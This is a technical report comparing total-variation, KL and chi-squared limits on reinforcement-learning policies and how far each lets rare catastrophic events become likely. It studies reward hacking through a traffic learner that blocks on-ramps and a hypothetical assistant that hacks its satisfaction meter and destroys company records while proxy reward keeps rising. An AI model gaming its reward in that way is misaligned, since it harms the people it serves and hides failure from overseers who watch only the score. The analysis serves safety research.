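# Total-variation and KL constraints on reinforcement-learning policies: what each guarantees about rare and unprecedented events

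## What does it mean to keep a learned policy close to a trusted one?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine over many rounds in which it acts, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. The learner gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one episode, or in the learner's lifetime if it never starts over. The policy's choices and the environment's responses both involve chance, so the policy and environment together determine the probability of every possible trajectory.

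Designers can seldom express everything they want as a number, so they use a proxy reward, a quantity that tends to rise when things go well. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average vehicle speed as the proxy, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps with the autonomous cars. Traffic on the highway then ran freely, and average speed rose even though the cars stuck on the ramps did not move. Measured by total commute time, this policy did about twenty-five times worse than one modelled on human driving. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

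Speed was linked to commute time, but only in the kind of driving that people do, and people almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp. This suggests letting the learner pursue the proxy only within some distance of behaviour that people already know and accept. The limit reduces performance somewhat, since the best-scoring policy may lie outside it. It also requires a measure of distance, and the choice of measure matters most for events that the familiar behaviour almost never produces.

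### The trusted, base and proposed policies

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues compare two such measures, total-variation distance and KL divergence, and prove results about both in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024; published in 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence). Their analysis involves three policies. The trusted policy, τ, is behaviour that people are willing to rely on, such as that of a group of human demonstrators. They assume only that τ avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. The base policy, β, is the one the constraint keeps the learner close to. The proposed policy, π, is what reinforcement learning produces under that constraint.

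In the simplest case, β and τ are the same. For example, a hospital that wanted a learner to stay close to a written dosing protocol could use the protocol itself as the base policy. But nobody has a formula for the probability that a person will take a given action, so when the trusted policy is human behaviour, developers train a model to predict what people do and use that model as β. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, β was Mixtral, an off-the-shelf language model; τ was, in effect, the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict; and π was the policy produced by further training on a reward.

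*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) likewise treats the demonstrator and the imitator as separate policies, because one mistake by an imitator can lead to events quite unlike those the demonstrator would have met. A learned β is a guess about τ, so limiting the distance between π and β only keeps π close to that guess. β may give some probability to things the demonstrators would never do, and a KL limit can then fail to stop π from doing them.

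### Total variation and KL divergence

Take two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The total-variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, where an event is any set of outcomes:

TV(π, β) = max over events A of |π(A) − β(A)| = ½ Σₓ |π(x) − β(x)|

The right-hand form adds up the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes, then halves the total because any probability π adds to some outcomes must be removed from others. (Some papers skip the halving and call the sum the ℓ1 distance, so their figures are twice as large.) TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that TV is a true distance. It is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the TV between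 two distributions never exceeds the sum of their TVs to a third. *PACT* (2026), a paper on the physical safety of robot manipulation, points out that the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their TV.

KL divergence starts instead from the probability ratio, π(x)/β(x), which is how many times likelier an outcome is under π than under β. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio, weighted by how often π produces each outcome:

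KL(π||β) = Σₓ π(x) ln( π(x) / β(x) )

KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

A coin shows both measures at work. Let β be a fair coin and let π land heads with probability 0.6. The probability ratio is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, and

TV = ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

KL(π||β) = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201 nats

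The two numbers are on different scales, so a KL of 0.02 does not indicate a closer match than a TV of 0.1. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), connects them. For this coin it gives an upper bound of 0.1003, barely above the true TV.

A small KL therefore guarantees a small TV, but not vice versa. Suppose β never lands tails and π lands tails once in a hundred flips. TV is only 0.01, but KL(π||β) is infinite because the ratio for tails divides by zero. If instead β lands tails once in a hundred flips and π never does, TV is still 0.01 and KL(π||β) is about 0.01 nats.

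KL depends on the order of the two distributions. For the 0.5 and 0.6 coins the order hardly matters (0.0201 nats one way, 0.0204 the other), but when one distribution contains a zero, it can make the difference between a negligible KL and an infinite one. The safety literature limits KL(π||β), with the proposed policy first. This order is useful for safety because any finite limit rules out doing something the base policy never does, although dropping something the base policy seldom does adds almost nothing to the KL.

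Other work uses the opposite order, which is easy to miss in the notation. Training a predictor β of human behaviour τ reduces KL(τ||β), which mostly corrects β for giving too little probability to things people do, and only weakly for giving probability to things they don't. *Density-Matrix Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its bound, on KL(new policy||old policy), reverses the order usual in trust-region methods, which limit how far a single training update may move a policy.

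### Limits, penalties and budgets

A designer can put a distance to work as a hard limit or as a penalty. A hard limit comes with a budget c, the largest TV or KL that the constraint allows, and the learner looks for the highest reward within it:

maximise E_π[reward] subject to KL(π||β) ≤ c

A penalty subtracts the distance from the reward instead:

maximise E_π[reward] − λ KL(π||β)

Here λ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the penalty as part of the popular method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences.

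A large enough gain in reward will justify any finite divergence under a KL penalty, so the penalty alone sets no limit, although people often call it a constraint. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried a constant KL penalty on each token (a word or piece of a word). Whenever the learner found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty far enough to prevent that, the learner never started to improve. They eventually designed a network whose KL from the base policy cannot exceed a number it takes as input, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole episode.

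If the reward is bounded, a penalty does imply a weaker cap. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The base policy incurs no penalty and scores at least 0, so the best penalised policy must also score at least 0, and its KL cannot exceed 1/λ. But this caps only an average over the states that π actually visits. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, assumes in one of its proofs that KL(π||β) stays below a fixed number in every state, and justifies this by the use of a KL penalty. A penalty alone does not guarantee this, because a state that π seldom visits adds little to the average, however far π departs from β there.

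### Single steps, trajectories and occupancy

Unlike a coin flip, a policy involves a series of actions, so a designer also has to decide which distributions to compare. The easiest to compute are the two policies' probabilities for the next action in a given situation. A language model already produces these probabilities for every token.

The comparison can also cover the whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. When π and β act in the same environment, the environment's factors cancel in the probability ratio, so the KL over the trajectory equals the expected sum of the KLs at each step. Cohen and colleagues constrain the largest value of this KL over all sequences of observations, so the limit holds no matter how the environment responds. They interpret it as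 the amount of evidence for π that an onlooker could expect to gather, in the worst case over observations, if π were choosing the actions and the onlooker did not know whether it was π or β.

A KL or TV budget means little until one knows whether it applies per step or per trajectory, because the two are not interchangeable. Between ten flips of the 0.6 coin and ten flips of the fair one, KL is 0.201 nats, ten times the figure for one flip, while TV rises from 0.1 to about 0.256.

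A designer can compare occupancy measures as well. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

where the term 1{…} equals 1 if the learner is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Their reason for using it is that small differences in single actions can add up to very different destinations. In a simulator of diabetes care, they show a policy whose insulin doses are close to the base policy's at each step, only slightly lower on the whole because the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. The patient's glucose nevertheless ends up far outside the healthy range. Step by step the two policies look alike, but their occupancy measures are far apart.

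Occupancy leaves out the order in which things happen, which can matter a lot for rare events. In a world with a single state, suppose one policy flips a fair coin ten times and another flips it once and repeats the result nine times. Each takes "heads" half the time on average, so their occupancy measures are equal. But the probability that all ten results match is 0.002 under the first policy and 1 under the second, so the trajectory distributions differ almost as much as two distributions can. All these distinctions vanish for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, if the reply counts as a single action.

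### Rare, excluded and unprecedented events

In this literature, an event can be any set of possible histories, including one that nobody could describe precisely in advance. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of histories after which the learner's next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House. Writers use "unprecedented" for at least three different properties of such events.

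A learner drives a delivery van that, under the base policy β, runs out of fuel on a motorway about once in ten thousand trips. This is a rare event because its probability under β is small but positive. The base policy never steers into oncoming traffic on purpose, so that is an excluded event, with probability exactly zero. The first delivery to a newly built street is an unprecedented event, which means only that it has not happened yet. It may be very likely, and it is probably harmless.

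Rare and excluded events are defined relative to a policy, while unprecedented events are defined relative to a history. The main theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concerns rare events, those that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from unprecedented events. By their definition, an event happens at time t if the history up to and including the action at t belongs to a specified set, and it has happened by time t if it happened at t or earlier. They describe an idealised learner that, with high probability, is never the first to cause a given event, though a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place may cause it first.

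A short induction extends this to excluded events. Suppose the event is "an action that the mentor would never take". The mentor never causes it, and the learner is never the first to cause it, so it never happens.

The formulas for TV and KL do not include whether an event has happened before, so either constraint affects an unprecedented event only through the probability that β gives it, which may be large, small or zero. Zero is less common than one might think, because the usual kind of language model gives every token some positive probability. When such a model is the base policy, every text has a positive probability, however small, including sentences that no demonstrator would ever write.

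## How likely can a rare event become under each constraint?

Let A be an event that people want to avoid, with probability p under the base policy β and probability q under the proposed policy π. A learner rewarded only for making A happen would raise q as far as the constraint allows. That maximum is an upper bound on q for every learner under the same constraint, whatever its reward, and it can be computed from p and the budget alone. A learner with an ordinary reward may stay well below it.

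The probabilities must cover the same stretch of behaviour as the budget. If the budget applies to a whole trajectory, p is the probability that A happens anywhere in the trajectory. A can also be a set of bad outcomes, in which case p is their total probability. The same reasoning applies to a precaution that β almost always takes, because skipping it is a rare event.

### Total variation and probability ratios

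By the definition of TV, a budget of ε means

q ≤ p + ε

The learner can reach this ceiling by moving probability ε from outcomes outside A to outcomes inside A. With ε = 0.01, an event that β produces once in a million trajectories can rise to a probability of 0.010001, about ten thousand times its old value. An event that β never produces can rise to 0.01. Once p is much smaller than ε, the ceiling is close to ε regardless of p's exact size, so a developer barely lowers it by making β more careful.

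A limit on probability ratios works quite differently. If π(x) ≤ kβ(x) for every outcome x, then adding up the outcomes in A gives

q ≤ kp

With k = 2, the one-in-a-million event can reach two in a million, and the excluded event stays at zero. The policy can still change a lot overall. For example, it could drop half of β's behaviour (by probability) and double the probability of the other half. Its TV from β would then be 0.5, but no rare event would be more than twice as likely as under β.

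### Reducing KL to a single event

KL is an average over all outcomes, so its effect on one event takes more work to find. The tool is the data-processing inequality. Suppose an onlooker sees only whether A happened and nothing else about the trajectory. Throwing away detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the KL between the two yes-or-no records cannot exceed the KL between the full distributions. Under a budget of B nats this gives

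q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π||β) ≤ B

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) use this reduction in *Fano's inequality for random variables* to prove limits on how well statistical methods can distinguish between hypotheses. Here, the reduction bounds q above by the largest value that satisfies the inequality.

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) shows that the reduction gives the lowest possible ceiling. In the paper, an adversary may reweight a classifier's data within a divergence limit, and A is the event that the classifier makes a mistake. For any reweighting, replacing the probability ratios inside A with their average inside A, and those outside A with their average outside A, leaves q unchanged. It also cannot raise the divergence, because a convex function of an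 average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality).

The smallest change to β that raises the probability of A from p to q therefore multiplies the probability of every trajectory in A by q/p and that of every other trajectory by (1 − q)/(1 − p). A policy can make exactly this change when A depends only on the policy's choices. If A also depends on randomness in the environment, the policy may be unable to rescale every trajectory this way, because it controls only the actions, and the true maximum probability of A may be lower.

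### Why KL grows so slowly with rarity

The inequality has no tidy solution for q, but two simple bounds show how it behaves. Expanding the logarithms splits the left side into q ln(1/p), a second term that is never negative, and the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, which enters with a minus sign. That entropy is at most ln 2. As Gerchinovitz and colleagues show, it follows that

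q ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

They also prove that the single-event KL is at most q ln(1/p) whenever q is at least p. The worst-case q is therefore at least B/ln(1/p), provided B is small enough that the event cannot become certain. For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/p) is 13.8. With a budget of 1 nat, the worst-case q is between 0.072 and 0.123, and solving the inequality numerically gives 0.095.

The upper bound is loose for small budgets because ln 2 is much larger than B. At 0.01 nats it gives 0.051, about thirty times the exact answer of 0.0016. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), a paper on finding communities in networks that depart from an assumed model, has a bound better suited to small budgets: q is at most the larger of 2B/(1 + ln(1/p)) and e√(2p). At the same budget, this bound gives 0.0038.

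KL grows slowly because it takes the logarithm of each probability ratio and weights it by π's probabilities. Suppose the learner raises an event's probability from one in a million to one in ten. The ratio is 100,000, but its logarithm is only 11.5, and weighting that by the new probability of one in ten gives 1.15 nats. The outcomes that became less likely reduce the total to 1.06 nats.

Making the event certain requires ln(1/p), or 13.8 nats. With a budget of B nats, a learner can therefore make an event certain if its own choices control the event and the event's base probability is at least e^(−B). This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and about 1 in 485 million for 20 nats.

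Any finite KL budget keeps excluded events at probability zero, so none of this applies to them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for making decisions that hold up under the worst distribution in a set, states the same property in measure-theoretic terms: every distribution within a finite KL of a baseline is absolutely continuous with respect to it.

### Chi-squared divergence

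Chi-squared divergence also averages over outcomes, but without the logarithm:

χ²(π||β) = Σₓ β(x) (π(x)/β(x) − 1)² = Σₓ π(x)²/β(x) − 1

The last form equals the average probability ratio under π, minus 1. A very large ratio can therefore make the divergence large even if π produces the outcome only occasionally. In the example above, where a one-in-a-million event rises to one in ten, the event alone adds 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence but only 1.15 nats to the KL.

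The data-processing inequality applies here too, and the yes-or-no record has a chi-squared divergence of (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). A budget of C gives

q ≤ p + √(C p(1 − p))

up to a maximum of 1, which the formula reaches when p is 1/(1 + C). Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the same expression, though they define the divergence as half the usual one, so C is twice their budget.

For small p the ceiling is close to √(Cp), so an event that is a hundred times rarer under β has a ceiling about ten times lower. Chi-squared belongs to the Cressie–Read family of divergences, indexed by an order m. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that for any fixed order above 1, the worst-case probability shrinks like p^(1 − 1/m) as p goes to zero. Chi-squared has order 2, which gives the square root. Higher orders bring the exponent closer to 1, the proportional scaling that a ratio limit gives. KL is the limit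 as m approaches 1, where B/ln(1/p) replaces the power law. Aigner-Horev and colleagues conclude that a KL limit permits much stronger amplification of rare events than any fixed member of the family with order above 1.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives the largest probability an event can reach for each of four base probabilities. The KL figures come from solving the exact inequality rather than from the simpler bounds.

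| Constraint | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010001 | 0.010000 | 0.01 |
| KL ≤ 0.01 nats | 0.0082 | 0.0016 | 0.00052 | 0 |
| KL ≤ 1 nat | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.043 | 0 |
| KL ≤ 10 nats | 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Chi-squared ≤ 1 | 0.033 | 0.0010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Probability ratio ≤ 2 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |

The budgets are on different scales, so comparing rows requires care, but three of the constraints nest. If no ratio exceeds 2, the average ratio cannot exceed 2 either, so chi-squared is at most 1. The average logarithm of the ratio is at most the logarithm of its average, so KL is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Every policy that meets the ratio limit in the last row therefore also meets the chi-squared and 1-nat limits. For p = 10⁻¹², the ceilings under these three constraints range from two in a trillion for the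 ratio limit to about one in twenty-three for the 1-nat limit.

A KL limit keeps an event at probability zero if β gives it probability zero, but if β gives it a small probability p, the ceiling on the event shrinks only roughly as 1/log(1/p). Suppose a developer improves β so that the probability of some disaster falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². Under a ratio limit, the ceiling on that disaster also falls by a factor of a million. Under a 1-nat KL limit, it roughly halves. Even if the base probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a 1-nat limit allows the event to reach a probability of 0.0045. Language models routinely assign probabilities this small. For example, a text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

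The risk one would tolerate determines how rare the event must be under β. To hold an event to 1 percent under a 1-nat KL budget, β must give it a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁶, and to hold it to one in a thousand, below about 10⁻⁴³⁸. With a chi-squared budget of 1, the corresponding figures are roughly one in ten thousand and one in a million. The designer could instead keep β and shrink the KL budget, but preventing the probability of a one-in-a-million event from more than doubling would require a budget of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, which leaves almost no room to learn anything.

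Cohen and colleagues defend KL partly by arguing that bad outcomes that are unlikely under β remain "very unlikely" under π. Whether this is true depends heavily on the KL budget. At 0.01 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome can rise to about 1 in 640, which some people would call very unlikely and others would find intolerable for a catastrophe. The claim fails as a general guarantee at the 10 and 20 nats they use in their experiments, since 20 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome certain. They also claim that outcomes impossible under β remain impossible under π, which is true at every finite budget.

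A TV budget of 0.01 sets a lower ceiling than a 1-nat KL budget for every rare event with base probability above about 10⁻⁴⁶, but it does so by severely restricting ordinary behaviour. With 1 nat of KL, a learner that controls its outcomes could confine itself to the best 37 percent of what β does, which would put it at a TV of 0.63 from β. With a TV budget of 0.01, it can shift only one percent of the probability in total, whether towards better driving or towards a crash.

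The worst case for many bad events together is also much smaller than the sum of their separate worst cases. Suppose a million disasters are mutually exclusive and each has base probability 10⁻¹². Under a KL limit of 1 nat, any one of them could reach probability 0.043. But the base probability that at least one happens is 10⁻⁶, so under the same limit that probability cannot exceed 0.095. To bound total risk, a designer should therefore apply the formula once, to the whole collection.

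### Converting between KL and TV

Each ceiling so far requires p. When p is unknown, a designer can use Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), to convert a KL budget into a TV budget, which limits the change in every event's probability. Pinsker's inequality follows from the single-event inequality. With p fixed, the single-event KL and its slope in q are both zero at q = p, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is at least 4. Integrating twice shows that the single-event KL is at least 2(q − p)². For the event whose probability differs most between π and β, |q − p| equals the TV, so KL(π||β) is at least 2TV².

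Pinsker's inequality stops being informative at 2 nats, where the bound reaches 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality covers larger budgets:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV stays below 1 for every finite KL, so π and β always overlap to some extent. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses both this inequality and Pinsker's to turn a limit on KL into limits on TV. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit up to a KL of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the tighter limit above that. At 1 nat, Pinsker's limits TV to 0.71 and Bretagnolle–Huber limits it to 0.80. At 10 nats, Pinsker's formula gives 2.24, which is no limit because TV cannot exceed 1, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.99998.

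Gerchinovitz and colleagues also prove a variant of Bretagnolle–Huber, 1 − TV ≥ e^(−1/e) e^(−KL), where e^(−1/e) is about 0.69. Which version is tighter depends on the KL. At 2 nats, the variant is slightly tighter, limiting TV to 0.91, while the square-root version limits it to 0.93.

These conversions are convenient but give loose bounds for rare events, because they ignore p. A KL budget of 0.01 nats converts to a TV of at most 0.071, which would let a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of about 0.071, some forty-five times the exact maximum of 0.0016. A refinement by Ordentlich and Weinberger, for which Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a new proof, takes p into account. For events with p below about 0.135, it implies q ≤ p + √(B/ln(1/p)). In this example that gives 0.027, still well above the exact maximum, so it is better to solve the single-event inequality directly when an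 estimate of p is available.

A bound on TV does not imply a bound on KL. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) points out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV while the KL between them is arbitrarily large. For the earlier coin that never lands tails under β, the TV is 0.01 and the KL is infinite.

TV and KL also differ sharply when β gives the event a tiny but nonzero probability. If β gives an event probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and π raises it to 0.01 and scales down the other outcomes in proportion, TV is 0.01 and KL is about 23 nats. If the event becomes even rarer under β while its probability under π stays at 0.01, KL grows without limit and TV stays at 0.01.

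A small TV implies a small KL under extra conditions, such as a limit on the probability ratio. If no ratio exceeds k, where k > 1, then KL is at most TV × k ln k/(k − 1), because the curve r ln r lies below the straight line joining its endpoints between r = 1 and r = k. With k = 2, a TV of 0.01 implies a KL below 0.014 nats.

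## What does a reward maximiser do within each limit?

A learner raises a rare event's probability to the maximum the constraint allows only if nothing else earns as much reward for the same divergence from the reference policy. Most proxy rewards also reward behaviour that people want, so the outcome depends on how the learner divides the allowed divergence between wanted and unwanted ways of earning reward.

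For example, an assistant might answer customers' complaints and be rewarded according to an automatic satisfaction meter. Each trajectory ends in one of three ways: the assistant sends an ordinary reply that leaves the customer no happier, sends a useful reply that solves the problem, or hacks the meter to show the maximum score, destroying the company's records in the process. People would call the third outcome a catastrophe, but it earns the highest reward.

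| Outcome | Probability under β | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899999 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe | 0.000001 | 1 |

The base policy's expected proxy reward is 0.06.

### Where probability goes under a TV limit

A TV limit of 0.1 lets the assistant move one tenth of the total probability from any outcomes to any others. It maximises expected proxy reward by moving this tenth from ordinary replies, which score lowest, to catastrophe, which scores highest. The probability of ordinary replies falls to 0.799999, that of catastrophe rises to 0.100001, and the expected proxy reward rises to 0.16. Useful replies stay at 0.1, even though they were a hundred thousand times more likely than catastrophe under β, because moving a unit of probability uses the same amount of TV wherever it goes.

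Cohen and colleagues state a general version of this as their Theorem 2. Let π be the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those within a TV limit of β. If π gives an action a higher probability than β does after the same history, then that action is optimal for the proxy reward. "Optimal" means that no other action at that point has a higher expected total proxy reward under the learner's model of the environment, assuming optimal actions afterwards. The theorem holds regardless of the quality of β, so even if β is a perfect copy of the trusted policy, every action that gains probability is one that an unconstrained maximiser could have chosen.

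The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π raises the probability of an action a that is not optimal. Then at least one complete sequence beginning with a is more likely under π than under β. Some other action a′ is better than a, and the learner could follow a′ with optimal actions to the end. Suppose we move a small probability δ from the first sequence to this second one. This lowers the sum of absolute differences by δ at the first sequence, because π gave that sequence more probability than β did. It raises the sum by at most δ at the second. The altered policy is therefore no further from β than π was, and it earns more, which contradicts the assumption that π was the best policy within the limit.

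This argument holds for the probabilities of complete sequences when the learner's actions alone determine the outcome, as when a language model writes a single text. But the theorem covers the probability of each action given the history so far, and in that form it can fail after the first step. Suppose a learner first goes left or right, each with probability 0.5 under β. Going right earns 1. Going left leads to a choice among three actions that earn 0, 0.5 and 0.6, which β takes with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The best use of a TV budget of 0.1 is to move all the probability of "left, then earn 0", which is exactly 0.1, to going right. After going left, the learner then takes each of the two remaining actions half the time. The probability of the action that earns 0.5 has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the action that earns 0.6 is better. The complete sequence "left, then earn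 0.5" still has probability 0.2, and the action became more likely after going left only because the learner no longer takes the action that earns 0.

The proof is also incomplete when observations are random. It moves probability between two exact sequences of actions and observations, but the learner controls only its actions, and it must set the probability of its first action before it sees later observations. A complete proof would have to move probability between whole plans, each with a response to every possible observation, and check that the result stays within the limit. Cohen and colleagues say only that suitable action probabilities are easy to define.

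The preprint's formula for TV omits the factor of 1/2, so for any fixed sequence of observations, a budget of 0.2 in the preprint corresponds to a budget of 0.1 in this report. The preprint also requires the distance to be strictly less than the budget. This usually leaves no best policy, because the learner can always do slightly better by moving slightly closer to the limit. Allowing the distance to equal the budget fixes this.

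None of these gaps removes the danger, which a much simpler policy also demonstrates. At the start of a trajectory, the learner draws a random number. With probability 1 − c it follows β to the end, and with probability c it follows the unconstrained optimum, π_opt. For every event A,

π(A) − β(A) = c (π_opt(A) − β(A))

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the TV between π and β is at most c. With c = 0.1, the assistant behaves exactly like the base policy in nine trajectories out of ten and always breaks into the meter in the other one. This policy earns 0.154, slightly less than the best policy's 0.16, because it gives up a tenth of the useful replies.

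### What a TV limit still guarantees

Cohen and colleagues conclude that metrics other than KL "behave much worse", with TV as their example. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because it concerns which actions gain probability, not how much. The total gain is at most c, so a whole-trajectory TV budget of one in a million adds at most one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. A 10-nat KL budget would let the assistant above cause a catastrophe in 72 percent of trajectories.

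The total-variation limit also caps the gain in expected reward. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a developer who sets the limit to allow at most one extra disaster per million trajectories can gain at most one millionth in expected reward. A KL limit sometimes allows a larger gain for the same added risk, because the KL divergence from shifting probability depends on which trajectories receive it.

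### The exponential form of the KL optimum

Consider the penalised objective, E_π[R] − λ KL(π||β), where R is the proxy reward. Adding a little probability to an outcome x earns R(x) and increases the penalty by λ(ln(π(x)/β(x)) + 1). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot help, so the net gain must be the same for every outcome. This means that R(x) − λ ln(π(x)/β(x)) is a constant, and solving for π gives

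π(x) = β(x) e^(R(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σₓ β(x) e^(R(x)/λ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) derives this formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that the solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave. A hard limit gives the same formula, with λ set so that the KL equals the budget, unless the budget is large enough for the learner to produce only top-scoring outcomes.

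Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with β as the prior and e^(R/λ) as the evidence. They point out that without the KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. When the learner's choices determine the outcome, the formula applies to whole outcomes. In a random environment, it applies to each action in turn, with R replaced by the highest penalised reward the learner can expect after that action.

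*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, uses the formula to compare two outcomes x and y:

π(x)/π(y) = (β(x)/β(y)) · e^((R(x) − R(y))/λ)

A given difference in reward multiplies the odds by the same factor whether x was common or rare under β. So if two outcomes earn the same reward and one was a million times rarer under β, it remains a million times rarer under π.

### The three outcomes under KL

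Suppose the assistant has a KL budget just large enough to earn a proxy reward of 0.16, the same as under the TV limit. That budget is 0.11 nats, and λ is about 0.51. The odds of a catastrophe relative to an ordinary reply rise by a factor of 7.2, while the odds of a useful reply rise by a factor of only 3.3. But useful replies started at one in ten and catastrophes at one in a million, so nearly all the extra reward comes from useful replies. The first line of the table below is the base policy, and each later line gives the best policy for a larger KL budget.

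| KL (nats) | λ | Ordinary | Useful | Catastrophe | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 |
| 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.41 |
| 2.36 | 0.058 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| 7.37 | 0.035 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

For the same proxy reward, catastrophe is about 17,000 times less likely under the KL limit than under the TV limit. The KL policy also changes more of the assistant's behaviour. Its TV distance from β is 0.167, so a TV limit of 0.1 would have ruled it out.

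Sending useful replies every time would use ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of the KL budget. As the budget approaches that figure, the policy can gain little more reward from ordinary replies, and any further gain has to come from making catastrophe more likely. The probability of catastrophe reaches 1 percent at about 2.4 nats and 50 percent at about 7.4. The proxy reward keeps rising as the budget grows, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

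The safety of the small budget also depends on the proxy rewarding useful replies. If the meter gave them 0, like ordinary ones, a learner with the same 0.11 nats would use the whole budget to make catastrophe more likely. Its probability would reach 1.3 percent, the highest any policy could achieve within that budget. KL had protected the company only because the assistant could gain reward with less divergence by giving useful replies.

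A fixed penalty gives a different result here. With λ held at 0.51 and useful replies earning nothing, catastrophe rises only to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, because the assistant has no budget that it must use up. More generally, if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and the formula implies

π(x) ≤ e^(1/λ) β(x)

for every outcome. At the exact optimum, a fixed penalty on a bounded reward therefore works like a limit on probability ratios, the kind of limit that quantilizers impose directly. But the factor grows very fast as the penalty weakens. It is 7.2 at λ = 0.51 and about 485 million at λ = 0.05. It also depends on the range of the total reward. If the reward accumulates over an episode to as much as 10, the factor becomes e^(10/λ). A developer who sets λ by looking at the rewards of ordinary episodes may badly underestimate it.

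### When no penalty weight works

In the example, sending useful replies every time earns 0.54 more reward than the base policy and raises the KL divergence from it to 2.3 nats, a gain of about 0.23 per nat. Causing a catastrophe every time earns another 0.4 but adds another 11.5 nats, a gain of only 0.035 per nat. For any penalty λ between 0.035 and 0.23, always sending useful replies therefore has a higher penalised reward than either the base policy or constant catastrophe.

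This range exists because catastrophe is much rarer under β than a useful reply. If β caused a catastrophe in one trajectory out of twenty, with the extra probability taken from ordinary replies, the switch would require only another 0.69 nats and raise reward by 0.58 per nat. Always replying usefully would raise reward by only 0.21 per nat over the base policy. A penalty strong enough to discourage the catastrophe would then discourage the useful behaviour too.

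*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looks for such a range in four gridworlds, which are small simulated environments laid out on a grid. The experiment compares a safe policy from early training, a policy that was trained on the proxy reward and hacks it, and a policy trained on the true reward. Each policy's score is its proxy reward minus λ times the distance between its occupancy measure and the safe policy's. A value of λ succeeds if the policy trained on the true reward scores highest.

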